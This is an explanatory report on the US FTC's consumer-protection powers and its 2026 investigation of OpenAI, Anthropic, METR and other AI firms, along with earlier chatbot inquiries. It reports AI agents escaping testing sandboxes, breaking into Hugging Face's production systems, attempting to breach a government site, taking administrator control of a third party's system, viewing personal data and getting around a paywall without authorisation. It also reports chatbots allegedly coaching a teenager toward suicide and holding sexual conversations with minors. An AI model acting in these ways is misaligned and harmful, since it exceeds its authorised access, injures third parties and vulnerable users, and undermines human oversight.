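# The US Federal Trade Commission's investigations of AI chatbot companies: powers, legal questions and likely outcomes

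## What is the Federal Trade Commission, and what can it do about a risky product?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US government's main consumer-protection agency. Congress created it in 1914 to stop unfair competition between businesses, and it still enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice. It also works to stop companies from cheating or harming consumers, including people who use chatbots. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and other AI developers over possible dangers to consumers from their technology. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. What the FTC can do next depends on laws that Congress wrote long before chatbots existed.

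At full strength, the agency has five commissioners, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms for seven-year terms. No more than three may come from one party, and the President picks the chair. The FTC lists only two in office, Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador. Under the statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Federal Trade Commission Act* (2020), the remaining commissioners keep all the commission's powers. But they have less independence from the White House than their predecessors had. In June 2026, the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to remove a Democratic commissioner for policy reasons, against 90 years of precedent, according to ABC News' *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (2026).

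Four offices work under the commissioners, according to the FTC's April 2026 statement to the Senate, *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026): a Bureau of Competition, a Bureau of Consumer Protection, a Bureau of Economics that supports the others, and an Office of Policy Planning. The Bureau of Consumer Protection handles most chatbot matters. The FTC says this bureau collects complaints, investigates and sues companies, drafts rules and educates the public through eight divisions and eight regional offices from Atlanta to Seattle. In November 2026, President Trump nominated the bureau's director, Chris Mufarrige, for one of the open commission seats, according to Godoy (2026), in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*.

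### Section 5

Most of the bureau's work rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act. The original version, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Federal Trade Commission* (1914), outlawed only "unfair methods of competition in commerce". This wording suited cases in which one business wronged another, but it made it much harder to act against a company that misled its customers without taking trade from a rival. In March 1938 Congress rewrote the section to add a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", so that harm to consumers was enough. That ban still stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*.

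A deceptive practice is a statement, omission or other conduct likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. For example, a company may be deceiving consumers if it advertises a chatbot as safe for children when it is not. An unfair practice is conduct likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Even a company that never promised safety may be acting unfairly if its chatbot hurts children who had no way to avoid the harm. Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute in 1994 to limit the FTC's power. The FTC may consider established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for that finding.

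Section 5 doesn't list products or set technical standards, so the FTC needs no new law to bring a case about a chatbot. It has used Section 5 in cases over hidden apartment fees, pills marketed as making teenagers taller, and a subscription from the ride-hailing company Uber that the agency said could take 23 screens to cancel. The facts must still fit one of the two definitions, and showing that a technology is dangerous isn't enough by itself to meet either.

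### No approval before release

A company doesn't need the FTC's permission to put an AI model on the market, whereas a drug maker needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine. In a memo on its own authority, the FTC (2025) describes powers to investigate, bring cases and make rules, but none to license products. It can hold up one kind of deal in advance, a large merger, because the parties must notify the government and wait before closing. Drug companies must also file certain agreements with the FTC, which neither approves nor rejects them.

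The FTC therefore acts mainly after the fact, though it doesn't always have to wait until someone is hurt. The unfairness test covers conduct that is "likely" to cause injury, and the agency may ask a federal court to halt a violation that a company is about to commit. It can also write general rules that define an unfair or deceptive practice in advance, but this is slow because the agency must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent and must offer informal hearings with limited rights of cross-examination for interested parties.

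The FTC's current leadership has shown little interest in making rules on AI. In the April testimony, the FTC contrasted "burdening innovation by regulation" with its own approach of pursuing companies that deceive people about AI products. Its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting machine-written text, is typical. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised nearly 99% accuracy for a detector that worked properly only on academic writing and otherwise did no better than a coin flip. The resulting order forbids Workado to make claims about how well such a product works without competent and reliable evidence, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy for the detector.

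### The course of a case

A case can start with information from almost any source. The bureau collects complaints on hundreds of subjects and uses them to find targets, and nothing in the statute stops staff from opening a file because of a newspaper story. However, a complaint to the FTC is only a tip. It doesn't start a lawsuit on behalf of the person who sends it, and that person can't sue directly under Section 5. The FTC's chart of who may enforce the consumer-protection parts of the act shows no enforcement powers for state authorities or private parties, so both have to rely on other laws.

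Staff then investigate, if necessary with civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests similar to subpoenas. The agency normally keeps this stage secret, so a public confirmation like the one in September 2026 is unusual. Its press office may allow staff to acknowledge an investigation once the target has disclosed it in a press release or public filing. The commissioners may also authorise disclosure when they think it is in the public interest.

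One possible outcome is that the agency closes the investigation. Since the investigation was secret, outsiders may never learn that it existed. To go further, the commissioners must have "reason to believe" that a company has broken or is breaking the law. For a case before the agency itself, they must also think that a proceeding would be in the public interest. "Reason to believe" is only the threshold for bringing charges, so news reports of an FTC complaint describe allegations that have not been proven.

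A company can sign a consent agreement instead of contesting the case. It accepts an order that governs its future conduct and gives up its right to challenge that order in court, but it does not have to admit liability. If the commissioners accept the agreement, they publish it, usually for thirty days of public comment, before deciding whether to make it final. A company can also settle much later, as Amazon did in September 2025 during the trial over its Prime subscriptions.

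If there is no settlement, the FTC has two places to take its case:

- **Its own administrative court.** The commission issues a complaint and sets a hearing at least thirty days away. FTC lawyers argue the case before an administrative law judge, who recommends either an order to stop the practice or dismissal. Either side may appeal to the commissioners, so the body that voted to bring the charges also gives the agency's final verdict on them. A company that loses has sixty days to go to a federal court of appeals, which must accept the commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them.
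- **A federal district court.** Under a different part of the act, Section 13(b), the FTC can ask a judge for an injunction without first deciding through its own process that the practice is illegal. The injunction may be temporary, to hold things still while an administrative case runs, or permanent "in proper cases".

The agency has more control over the factual findings when it uses its own administrative process, but if it goes to court, a judge who had no part in bringing the case decides it and can issue a binding injunction sooner.

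The FTC usually seeks an order against the company. An administrative order generally becomes binding sixty days after it is served, and the FTC monitors compliance with all its orders. Much of the threat to a company comes from the order, because a first violation of Section 5 usually carries no fine, but a company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation. If the company continues to disobey the order, each day counts as a separate offence under the U.S. Code. A federal court sets the amount of the penalty.

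The commission may also reopen and undo an order when facts or law have changed or when the public interest requires it. In 2024 it imposed an order on Rytr, an AI company whose writing service could generate large numbers of product reviews. Under its present leadership, the agency set that order aside, concluding that neither theory in the original complaint had a basis in law. Ferguson, then a commissioner, had dissented from the complaint.

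### Studies and investigations

News coverage often uses "probe" or "inquiry" for both FTC investigations and FTC studies. The FTC opens an investigation to find out whether particular companies broke the law, and this can lead to a lawsuit. Its studies are meant to help it understand how an industry works and usually end in a report. For studies, the agency relies on Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business and practices without a specific law-enforcement purpose. It may publish parts of what it learns. One such study led to a 2016 report on patent assertion entities, which are firms that make their money by enforcing patents.

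The FTC has now used both studies and law-enforcement investigations to examine chatbots. In September 2025 it sent 6(b) orders to seven companies for a study of how companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user, affect young people. A year later it confirmed another inquiry, which is a law-enforcement investigation. The difference matters less to the companies than it might seem, because a 6(b) order is also compulsory and a court can enforce it. The FTC also classes Section 6(b) among its investigative powers, so a company that receives a study order can't be sure that it won't face a case later. But a 6(b) order is weaker evidence than a law-enforcement investigation that the agency suspects the company of anything.

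### Whom the FTC can sue

The FTC has broad authority, but Section 5 has long exempted banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, airlines, and common carriers, which are businesses such as railways and telephone companies that carry goods or messages for the public. These industries have their own statutes and mostly their own regulators. Their exemptions do not extend to their suppliers. If a bank puts a chatbot on its website, banking regulators oversee the bank's conduct, but the FTC still has authority over the AI company that sold it the model.

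Section 5 also applies to foreign companies, because it covers practices abroad that cause, or are likely to cause, reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States. That provision expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

The FTC's authority over nonprofits is less clear. The FTC Act applies to corporations, and the U.S. Code defines a corporation for this purpose as a body that carries on business "for its own profit or that of its members". A genuine charity does not meet that definition, but a nonprofit trade association that exists to make money for its member companies can, because the test depends on whose profit the organisation serves and not only on its label. The FTC has nonetheless sent demands to nonprofits, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical bodies in January 2026, as part of an inquiry into claims about gender-related care for minors.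 The recipients' challenges were still in litigation when the agency testified that April.

This question comes up with AI companies because several of them describe their purpose in charitable terms. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Its incorporation papers, quoted in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), give that purpose as building and looking after advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". Anthropic still meets the definition because it has shareholders and carries on business for their gain.

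OpenAI is in the same position, although it began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it finished restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation under an agreement with California's attorney general, as the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* describes. That arrangement was still in place in December 2026, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported the value of the nonprofit's interests at the end of 2025. The charity's control does not put the corporation outside the FTC's jurisdiction, because the corporation has outside investors and also works for their profit. The FTC would find it harder to sue the Foundation itself, but ChatGPT is the corporation's product.

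## What is the FTC investigating at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies?

In its 2026 investigation, the FTC is examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have engaged in unfair or deceptive practices that put consumers at risk. The agency has confirmed only that the investigation exists, that OpenAI and Anthropic have received demands for documents, and that executives at Anthropic and people at other AI companies have received demands to testify. Public knowledge of which documents the FTC demanded comes from one unnamed person and from Anthropic, which described its legal risks to investors while preparing to go public. The FTC has not announced charges against anyone in this investigation.

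### From the summer to 30 September

The FTC opened the investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The New York Post broke the story on 30 September. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation to Axios that day, according to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). The Associated Press also received confirmation but no further comment, according to its story in SecurityWeek, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026).

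Other details from that day have weaker backing. An unnamed senior FTC official told Reuters that the investigation was industry-wide and that the agency planned to demand information and compel executives to testify. The first version of ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) relied on an unnamed source for the investigation's existence. A senior official later told ABC News that the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts, according to a blog summary, Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). That wording comes from Section 5, so the FTC appears to be relying on its general consumer-protection power and not on a law specific to AI.

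The investigation seems to have started before the incident that did most to draw attention to it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. The accounts of the timing differ slightly:

- Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, an article for the news site Semafor, report that the FTC launched the investigation before the incident itself.
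- Walker reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which could have been some time after the break-in.
- The official who spoke to Reuters made a narrower claim. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson already had concerns about the companies before the break-in, which then made the issue more urgent.

If CBS News and Walker are both right, the FTC opened its investigation between the start of summer and 21 July. The Hugging Face incident therefore probably didn't prompt the investigation, though it may explain why the agency sped up. The FTC has not said why it began.

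About a week before the confirmation, Ferguson gave one public hint of his thinking. According to Reuters, he suggested that developers should be liable for any harm if they instruct AI agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, often with little supervision. His suggestion concerns who should pay for damage and doesn't settle whether the same conduct is unfair or deceptive to consumers.

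### The incidents the companies disclosed

A safety incident here means an event in which an AI system acted outside its authorised limits. OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported incidents in which their agents escaped from testing environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News. These environments are meant to be isolated so that a model can attempt risky tasks without affecting real systems.

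In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models got out and compromised parts of the production infrastructure that runs the platform's live service. Reuters describes the attack as large-scale. Walker reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach on 29 September, alleging an unfair business practice that threatened serious harm to the public. OpenAI has also faced questions about an earlier episode. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) links to a September story with a headline about an OpenAI agent's attempt to breach a government site in May, when its task was only to retrieve data.

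Anthropic described its own incidents in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it offers shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) summarises that part of the filing. Four models broke out of their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic attributed this to an error in cybersecurity testing with an outside partner, which left the environment connected to the internet when web access should have been off. In one case, an early version of a model took administrator control of a third party's system, changed its settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models tried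 to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another.

Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed, but CBS News had written in September that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported escapes. The filing may partly add detail to events that were already public.

Two more incidents involving Anthropic became public in October. According to Almazora, the company disclosed on 25 October that Claude had got around a paywall and collected aggregate voter counts for the state of Georgia without human authorisation. The counts were publicly available and did not identify individual voters. Earlier that month, a presidential task force that Ferguson co-chairs told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. It was responding to what *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) calls Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems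 (quotation marks in the original).

The total number of incidents is uncertain. Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of which the public had not heard about, according to Walker. Some may turn out to be harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many people or organisations suffered harm, though it gives an idea of how much material the FTC could ask to see.

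The disclosed incidents do not fit easily into an investigation of consumer harm. Hugging Face is a business, Anthropic's filing mentions one person whose data a model viewed, and at least some of the models were not yet on sale. Few of the people affected seem to have been using ChatGPT or Claude at the time. The FTC could still connect the incidents to consumers, for example by comparing them with what the companies told the public about safety. Its requests for documents suggest it is keeping that option open.

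### The document demands of 14 October

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which most headlines called subpoenas. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News the next day and said they were meant to gather information about potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency declined to comment further.

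A person familiar with the matter gave Curi a fuller description. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, and together they ask for four sorts of material:

- documents about security incidents, which could show what happened, whom it affected and when the company learned of it
- documents about safeguarding practices, which could show what precautions the company took and which ones it decided against
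- marketing materials, which the agency could compare with what the company knew internally
- documents about privacy policies, which matter if an agent or a chatbot handled personal data in ways that people did not expect

The uses suggested in this list are inferences from how Section 5 works. The source described the categories but not what the FTC hopes to find in them.

Anthropic's filing supports much of this account. According to Almazora, the company told investors that the demand it received seeks material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. These categories are broader than the ones Curi's source gave, but compatible with them. Only marketing lacks an obvious counterpart, and it would normally come under consumer protection. The description of OpenAI's demand still depends on one unnamed person.

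Headlines about the demands tended to stress safety incidents, but the FTC described the demands in terms of consumer protection. A serious security failure, such as a model escaping from a test, doesn't necessarily mislead or injure consumers, and a company can mislead consumers without having had one. The request for marketing and privacy documents suggests that FTC staff are interested in more than the break-ins, but it doesn't show that they have found a false claim.

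On the same day, eight states filed a separate case against OpenAI under consumer protection laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). They allege that OpenAI misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The FTC, by contrast, is still collecting evidence.

### The testimony demands of 26 October

Twelve days later, on 26 October, the FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify, a spokesperson told Axios (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them or their employers.

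This disclosure was firmer than the one about the contents of the document demands because it came from the agency's spokesperson, but it leaves OpenAI's position unclear. In September the senior official who spoke to Reuters had named OpenAI among the organisations whose executives the FTC planned to question, but the agency has not confirmed that anyone there received a demand. As far as Curi could establish, only OpenAI and Anthropic had received document demands by then. The people at "other AI companies" might therefore work at OpenAI, at firms that had not yet had to produce documents, or both.

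On the same day, Anthropic made public its share-offering document, in which it warned that its views on AI safety might expose it to "disproportionate regulatory action". Curi suggests that the new demands appear to confirm this, but the known facts give that reading limited support. Anthropic is the only company the FTC has named as having executives who must testify, but at least one other company also has people who must testify.

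### Why METR?

METR is the most puzzling name in the coverage because it is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and doesn't sell a chatbot. The official who spoke to Reuters said the FTC planned to demand information and testimony from METR, OpenAI and Anthropic. Capelouto and Gold go further and say the FTC is investigating METR, which they call a prominent safety watchdog, along with the leading AI companies.

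The FTC has not publicly explained its interest in METR. It most likely wants evidence from METR. An organisation that tests AI models may hold results, correspondence or incident reports that would help the agency check what a developer knew about its product. This would fit with what the unnamed source told Curi in October, that the FTC would later send demands to third-party AI organisations. The FTC would also find it difficult to bring a case against METR because METR is a nonprofit.

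But the FTC's January demands to medical nonprofits make it hard to rule out an interest in METR itself. The agency might conceivably have questions about METR's published findings on AI systems, but there is no public evidence that it does. The agency also has not confirmed that METR has received a demand.

### How the companies have responded

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to requests for comment from Axios or Reuters on 30 September. Stanciuc reports that, after the document demands, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that safety "remains a top priority" and that the company would "engage constructively with the FTC". That commitment leaves OpenAI free to object to particular requests. Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic in the coverage at that point.

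Anthropic's fullest public response is in its S-1, where, according to Curi, it told investors that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. The design changes would matter more to people who use Claude, because they would affect the product. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also listed the inquiry among its open disputes with Washington, which include a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk.

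Almazora reports that, beyond the investigation, Anthropic warns that its models and services could attract claims for product liability, negligence, consumer protection violations and failure to warn. Those claims might arise from what a model writes, what an autonomous agent does or how a customer uses the technology. Anthropic said the law has not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, and that the answer could affect how much liability the company bears.

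Anthropic's share-offering filing is good evidence that the company received a demand and of what it thinks might follow, but much weaker evidence of what the FTC intends. It is not a prediction that the FTC will force Anthropic to redesign Claude. Companies have good reason to list every plausible danger in such a document, since investors may sue over a serious risk that was left out. The cover also carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the filing's accuracy.

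OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed some of their plans in recent months, but nothing public links these decisions to the FTC. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused higher-risk training environments after its models had escaped. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next major model by more than a month, saying it wanted better protection against theft. According to Walker, OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would halt the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of poor results in safety testing. That was two days before the FTC confirmed its investigation and more than two weeks before the first known demands, although the companies may have known earlier that the agency was interested.

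### What is not public

As of early December 2026, the testimony demands of 26 October appear to be the latest publicly known step in the investigation. There seem to be no reports since then of a company or executive challenging a demand, anyone testifying, or a complaint or settlement. It is hard to tell from this whether the investigation is progressing, because the FTC normally keeps this stage secret and companies often negotiate privately over what they must provide.

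The FTC has not published the demands or a full list of the companies it is investigating. Outsiders don't know the deadlines, the period the requests cover, or the names of the executives who must testify. The agency also hasn't said which products or statements it considers suspect. It is unclear, for instance, whether the investigation includes the effects of companion chatbots on young people, the subject of the 2025 chatbot study, or is mainly about agents that break into computer systems.

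The FTC also has not explained what concern led it to open its investigation in the summer. Semafor reports that the investigation began before the Hugging Face incident. If so, the original concern could be something that later coverage has given little attention, such as privacy or advertising.

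## What had the FTC asked chatbot companies before 2026?

Before the 2026 investigation, the FTC had made three known inquiries into chatbots. In July 2023 it demanded records from OpenAI about false statements, data security and model training. In January 2025 it sent the Justice Department a complaint against Snap, which runs Snapchat, over possible harm to young users from its My AI chatbot. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. As of early December 2026, none of these inquiries appears to have led to a lawsuit, a settlement or a published report, but the questions show what FTC staff worry about.

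### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

This inquiry became public through a leak on 13 July 2023, when the Washington Post published a redacted copy of the civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent OpenAI, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*. The demand was 20 pages long, according to The Star's *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023), and the trade publication CIO Dive counted 49 requests in it, each with several parts.

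According to the law firm Mintz (2023), the FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive practices in privacy or data security, and whether it had used such practices in ways that risked harm to consumers, "including reputational harm".

The second question arose because chatbots can "hallucinate", producing false statements that read like facts. The FTC asked what OpenAI had done about its products' potential to make false, misleading or disparaging statements about real people. It also asked for a detailed description of every complaint OpenAI had received about such statements, according to another law firm, Benesch. The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023) links the FTC's interest to hallucination and reports that FTC cases about damage to reputation are rare. A month before the leak, a Georgia radio host had sued OpenAI for defamation,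 alleging that ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzling money. Someone in that position may never have used ChatGPT, so it is unclear how easily the FTC could have treated him as an injured consumer.

The FTC asked OpenAI about a bug that had exposed information about users' chats and payments, according to PYMNTS. It also asked how OpenAI kept personal information and how it handled plugins and other connections between its models and outside software. The questions on training covered the period from mid-2020. For each large language model, OpenAI had to describe the training data, how it got the data, what kinds of content the data included and how it vetted the sources.

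In its 2023 demand, the FTC also asked about OpenAI's marketing, so that demand overlaps with those of 2026. The clearest addition in 2026 is the focus on AI agents breaking into other people's systems, which was not yet a practical concern in 2023.

An AI ethics group had asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI a few months before the demand became public, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was sceptical of the inquiry. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), he asked the FTC to explain its authority over AI and to say whether it planned to evaluate the data that companies use to train language models.

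The FTC doesn't seem to have announced any outcome. It may have closed the inquiry quietly, left it dormant or made it part of later work.

### The complaint about Snap's My AI

Snap launched My AI in 2023. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's technology and can suggest a dinner recipe or help plan a trip, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). It is part of an app that many teenagers use every day.

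On 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump returned to office, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department. The FTC explained in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) that the investigation grew out of a check on whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement, and that staff then looked into other possible violations. The commissioners found reason to believe that Snap was breaking the law or was about to, and the agency cited alleged "risks and harms to young users".

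The complaint has never become public, so outsiders don't know what My AI allegedly told young people or exactly which rules Snap allegedly broke. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) describes the matter as a potential child privacy case and points to COPPA, the law on collecting data from children under 13. The FTC's statement mentions only the FTC Act. According to Bloomberg Law, the FTC did not sue by itself because it must refer a case to the Justice Department if it alleges a breach of a settlement or wants civil penalties.

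The commission's three Democrats voted for the referral, while the FTC recorded its two Republicans, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, as absent from the closed meeting. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), Ferguson called the meeting "farcical" and argued that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He gave no detailed argument because the complaint was secret, but promised one if the Justice Department filed it.

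Snap made some of the same objections. It told reporters that the complaint relied on inaccuracies, identified no tangible harm and raised serious First Amendment concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap’s AI Chatbot to Justice Department*.

Ferguson became chairman on 20 January, and for months there was no public news of the complaint. In August 2025 Snap was still telling investors that My AI was under regulatory scrutiny (Swift, *Snap warns of continued regulatory risk from US 'My AI' chatbot probe*, 2025). A month later Rebecca Slaughter, one of the Democrats who had voted for the referral, said on CNBC, "We don't know what has happened to that complaint" (Newsio, *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint*, 2025).

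Snap said in its *2025 Annual Report*, published in early 2026, that the Justice Department had let the legal time limit pass, which returned the complaint to the FTC. Snap added that the FTC had done nothing more to advance the complaint and that it had "no indication" that the FTC would. In May 2026 the FTC's page for the case still listed only the two statements from January 2025.

The complaint therefore seems to have been abandoned, although the FTC has not announced that it dropped it. Ferguson's opposition is the most likely reason for the FTC's inaction, but neither agency has publicly explained its decision.

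### Why the FTC opened the 2025 chatbot study

The FTC under Ferguson opened its study of companion chatbots in September 2025, eight months after he objected to the Snap complaint. Snap was among the companies the agency questioned.

Events that year had drawn attention to the subject. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life in April after long conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the chatbot had coached him in planning his death. A Florida mother had already sued the companion app Character.AI over the suicide of her teenage son, who she said had developed an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a chatbot. *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* (Ortutay, 2025) describes both lawsuits. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026)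 reports that families settled five wrongful-death lawsuits involving Character.AI in January 2026. Such settlements do not establish whether a chatbot caused a death.

Sexual conversations were also a concern. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal guidance at Meta allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Forty-four attorneys general wrote to 13 technology companies on 25 August, warning that they would hold the companies accountable for how their chatbots treated children, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

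The commissioners voted 3-0 for the study. All three supported it, but they stressed different things:

- Ferguson said in the FTC's announcement that protecting children online was a top priority, and so was "fostering innovation". He presented the study as a way to learn what companies were doing.
- Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, noted that she had already urged the agency to do such a study. She was troubled by reports that employees had warned their companies about releasing companion chatbots without enough protection for young users.
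- Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, began with Adam Raine's death. He called chatbots "products like any other" and said the FTC should not hesitate to act if later law-enforcement inquiries showed violations.

The commissioners gave their joint reasons in the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*. They cited media reports that some companies had released companion chatbots without properly checking for dangers to children. A chatbot might tell a child how to do something violent or illegal, or draw a minor into indecent role-play. The commissioners also worried that children would confide in a chatbot as they would in a friend, and that companies might then sell or exploit what the children said.

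### What the FTC asked the seven companies

On 11 September 2025 the FTC announced orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta (Instagram's parent company), OpenAI, Snap and xAI (the maker of Grok). Anthropic was not on the list.

The study covers more than the apps people would normally call companions. The definition in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) includes any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. A general assistant such as ChatGPT clearly meets that definition.

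Each company had 45 days to answer 23 numbered items, many of them long. Most of the questions covered the period since January 2022, and a company official had to swear to the answers.

The FTC asked how each company makes money from its chatbots, whether through subscriptions, advertising, in-app purchases or the use and sale of personal data. It also asked for monthly revenue by age group and any link the company had drawn between income and the time people spend chatting. Companies had to provide their plans for making chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors.

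The usage figures had to include the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles for minutes of use per day. Only the heaviest 5% of users exceed the 95th percentile. These figures could reveal a small group who spend many hours with a chatbot, which an average might hide.

Some services let people chat with a character, such as a celebrity or an invented friend. For each age group, the FTC asked for the 100 most popular characters, ranked by number of users and by how often and how long people talked to them. For the top 25, it also asked for the system prompts, which are standing instructions that shape how a character behaves. Companies also had to explain how they design, review and approve characters, including those that users create, and when they withdraw them.

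In a separate item, the FTC asked each company how it decided whether to allow sexual conversations, how it trained its chatbots to respond to them and how common they were among minors. The answers could help staff tell whether sexual content reached minors because a filter failed or because the company chose to allow it.

**Testing before and after release.** The FTC asked what each company tested before it released a chatbot or a major update, what standard the product had to meet and who approved the release. Companies had to list the safeguards they had considered, including those they rejected, and explain their choices. They also had to describe how they watched for problems after release. For each chatbot response that a company had linked to harm, the FTC wanted the date, the user's age group and what the company did about it.

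The FTC also requested all documents about concerns that employees or contractors had raised. These documents could matter a great deal in a later case because they might show that a company knew about a danger and decided not to fix it.

Companies had to describe every method they used, or had considered, to check or estimate a user's age, and explain what happens when a user's messages suggest they are a child. The FTC also asked how many complaints indicated that a user might be under 13, the age below which COPPA applies.

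The FTC asked for advertisements, help pages and other statements that told users and parents what the chatbots can do, their risks, their intended audience and their parental controls. It also asked what companies had told app stores when seeking an age rating. The requests covered characters that claim to be licensed professionals and any recommendations that a third party had paid for.

Companies had to state whether each parental control or other safety setting was on by default and how many people had chosen to use it. A control may do little good if parents have to find it and switch it on themselves.

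The FTC counted conversations with chatbots as personal information. It asked companies what they infer from these conversations, how long they keep them, who can read them, whether users or parents can delete them, and which outside companies receive or buy them.

This last question may already matter at Character.AI. The commentator Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, wrote that a bidder had offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories, on condition that they could be transferred without asking users again. Brinsa's site refers to a bankruptcy filing, but the site is a weak source for a claim this serious unless court records confirm it.

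The companies said little publicly about the orders. According to Ortutay, Character.AI and Snap said they looked forward to working with the FTC, while Meta declined to comment. OpenAI and Meta had announced new protections for teenagers earlier that month. OpenAI planned to let parents link their accounts to their child's and receive a warning if the child seemed to be in acute distress. Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and inappropriate romance with teenagers. The study did not cause these changes, which came before the orders, but lawsuits and press coverage may have.

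### Has the FTC published its report?

The FTC does not appear to have published a report or any findings from the study as of early December 2026. The agency gave no completion date when it began the study (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). DLA Piper's lawyers noted at the time that such studies often take years.

The latest public news came on 23 June 2026, when Ferguson spoke to the regulatory news service MLex. The report was still forthcoming, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). Ferguson said the report could give lawmakers hard evidence in a debate that relies heavily on anecdotes and a few prominent cases. He also said the study would inform the FTC's enforcement strategy on chatbots, but signalled that the agency would be cautious at first.

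His remarks complicate DLA Piper's assurance that the FTC does not use the answers to such orders for law enforcement, since staff could use what they learn to decide whom to investigate and which documents to demand. The commissioners also authorised staff to use any compulsory process available to the agency in the inquiry, not just 6(b) orders.

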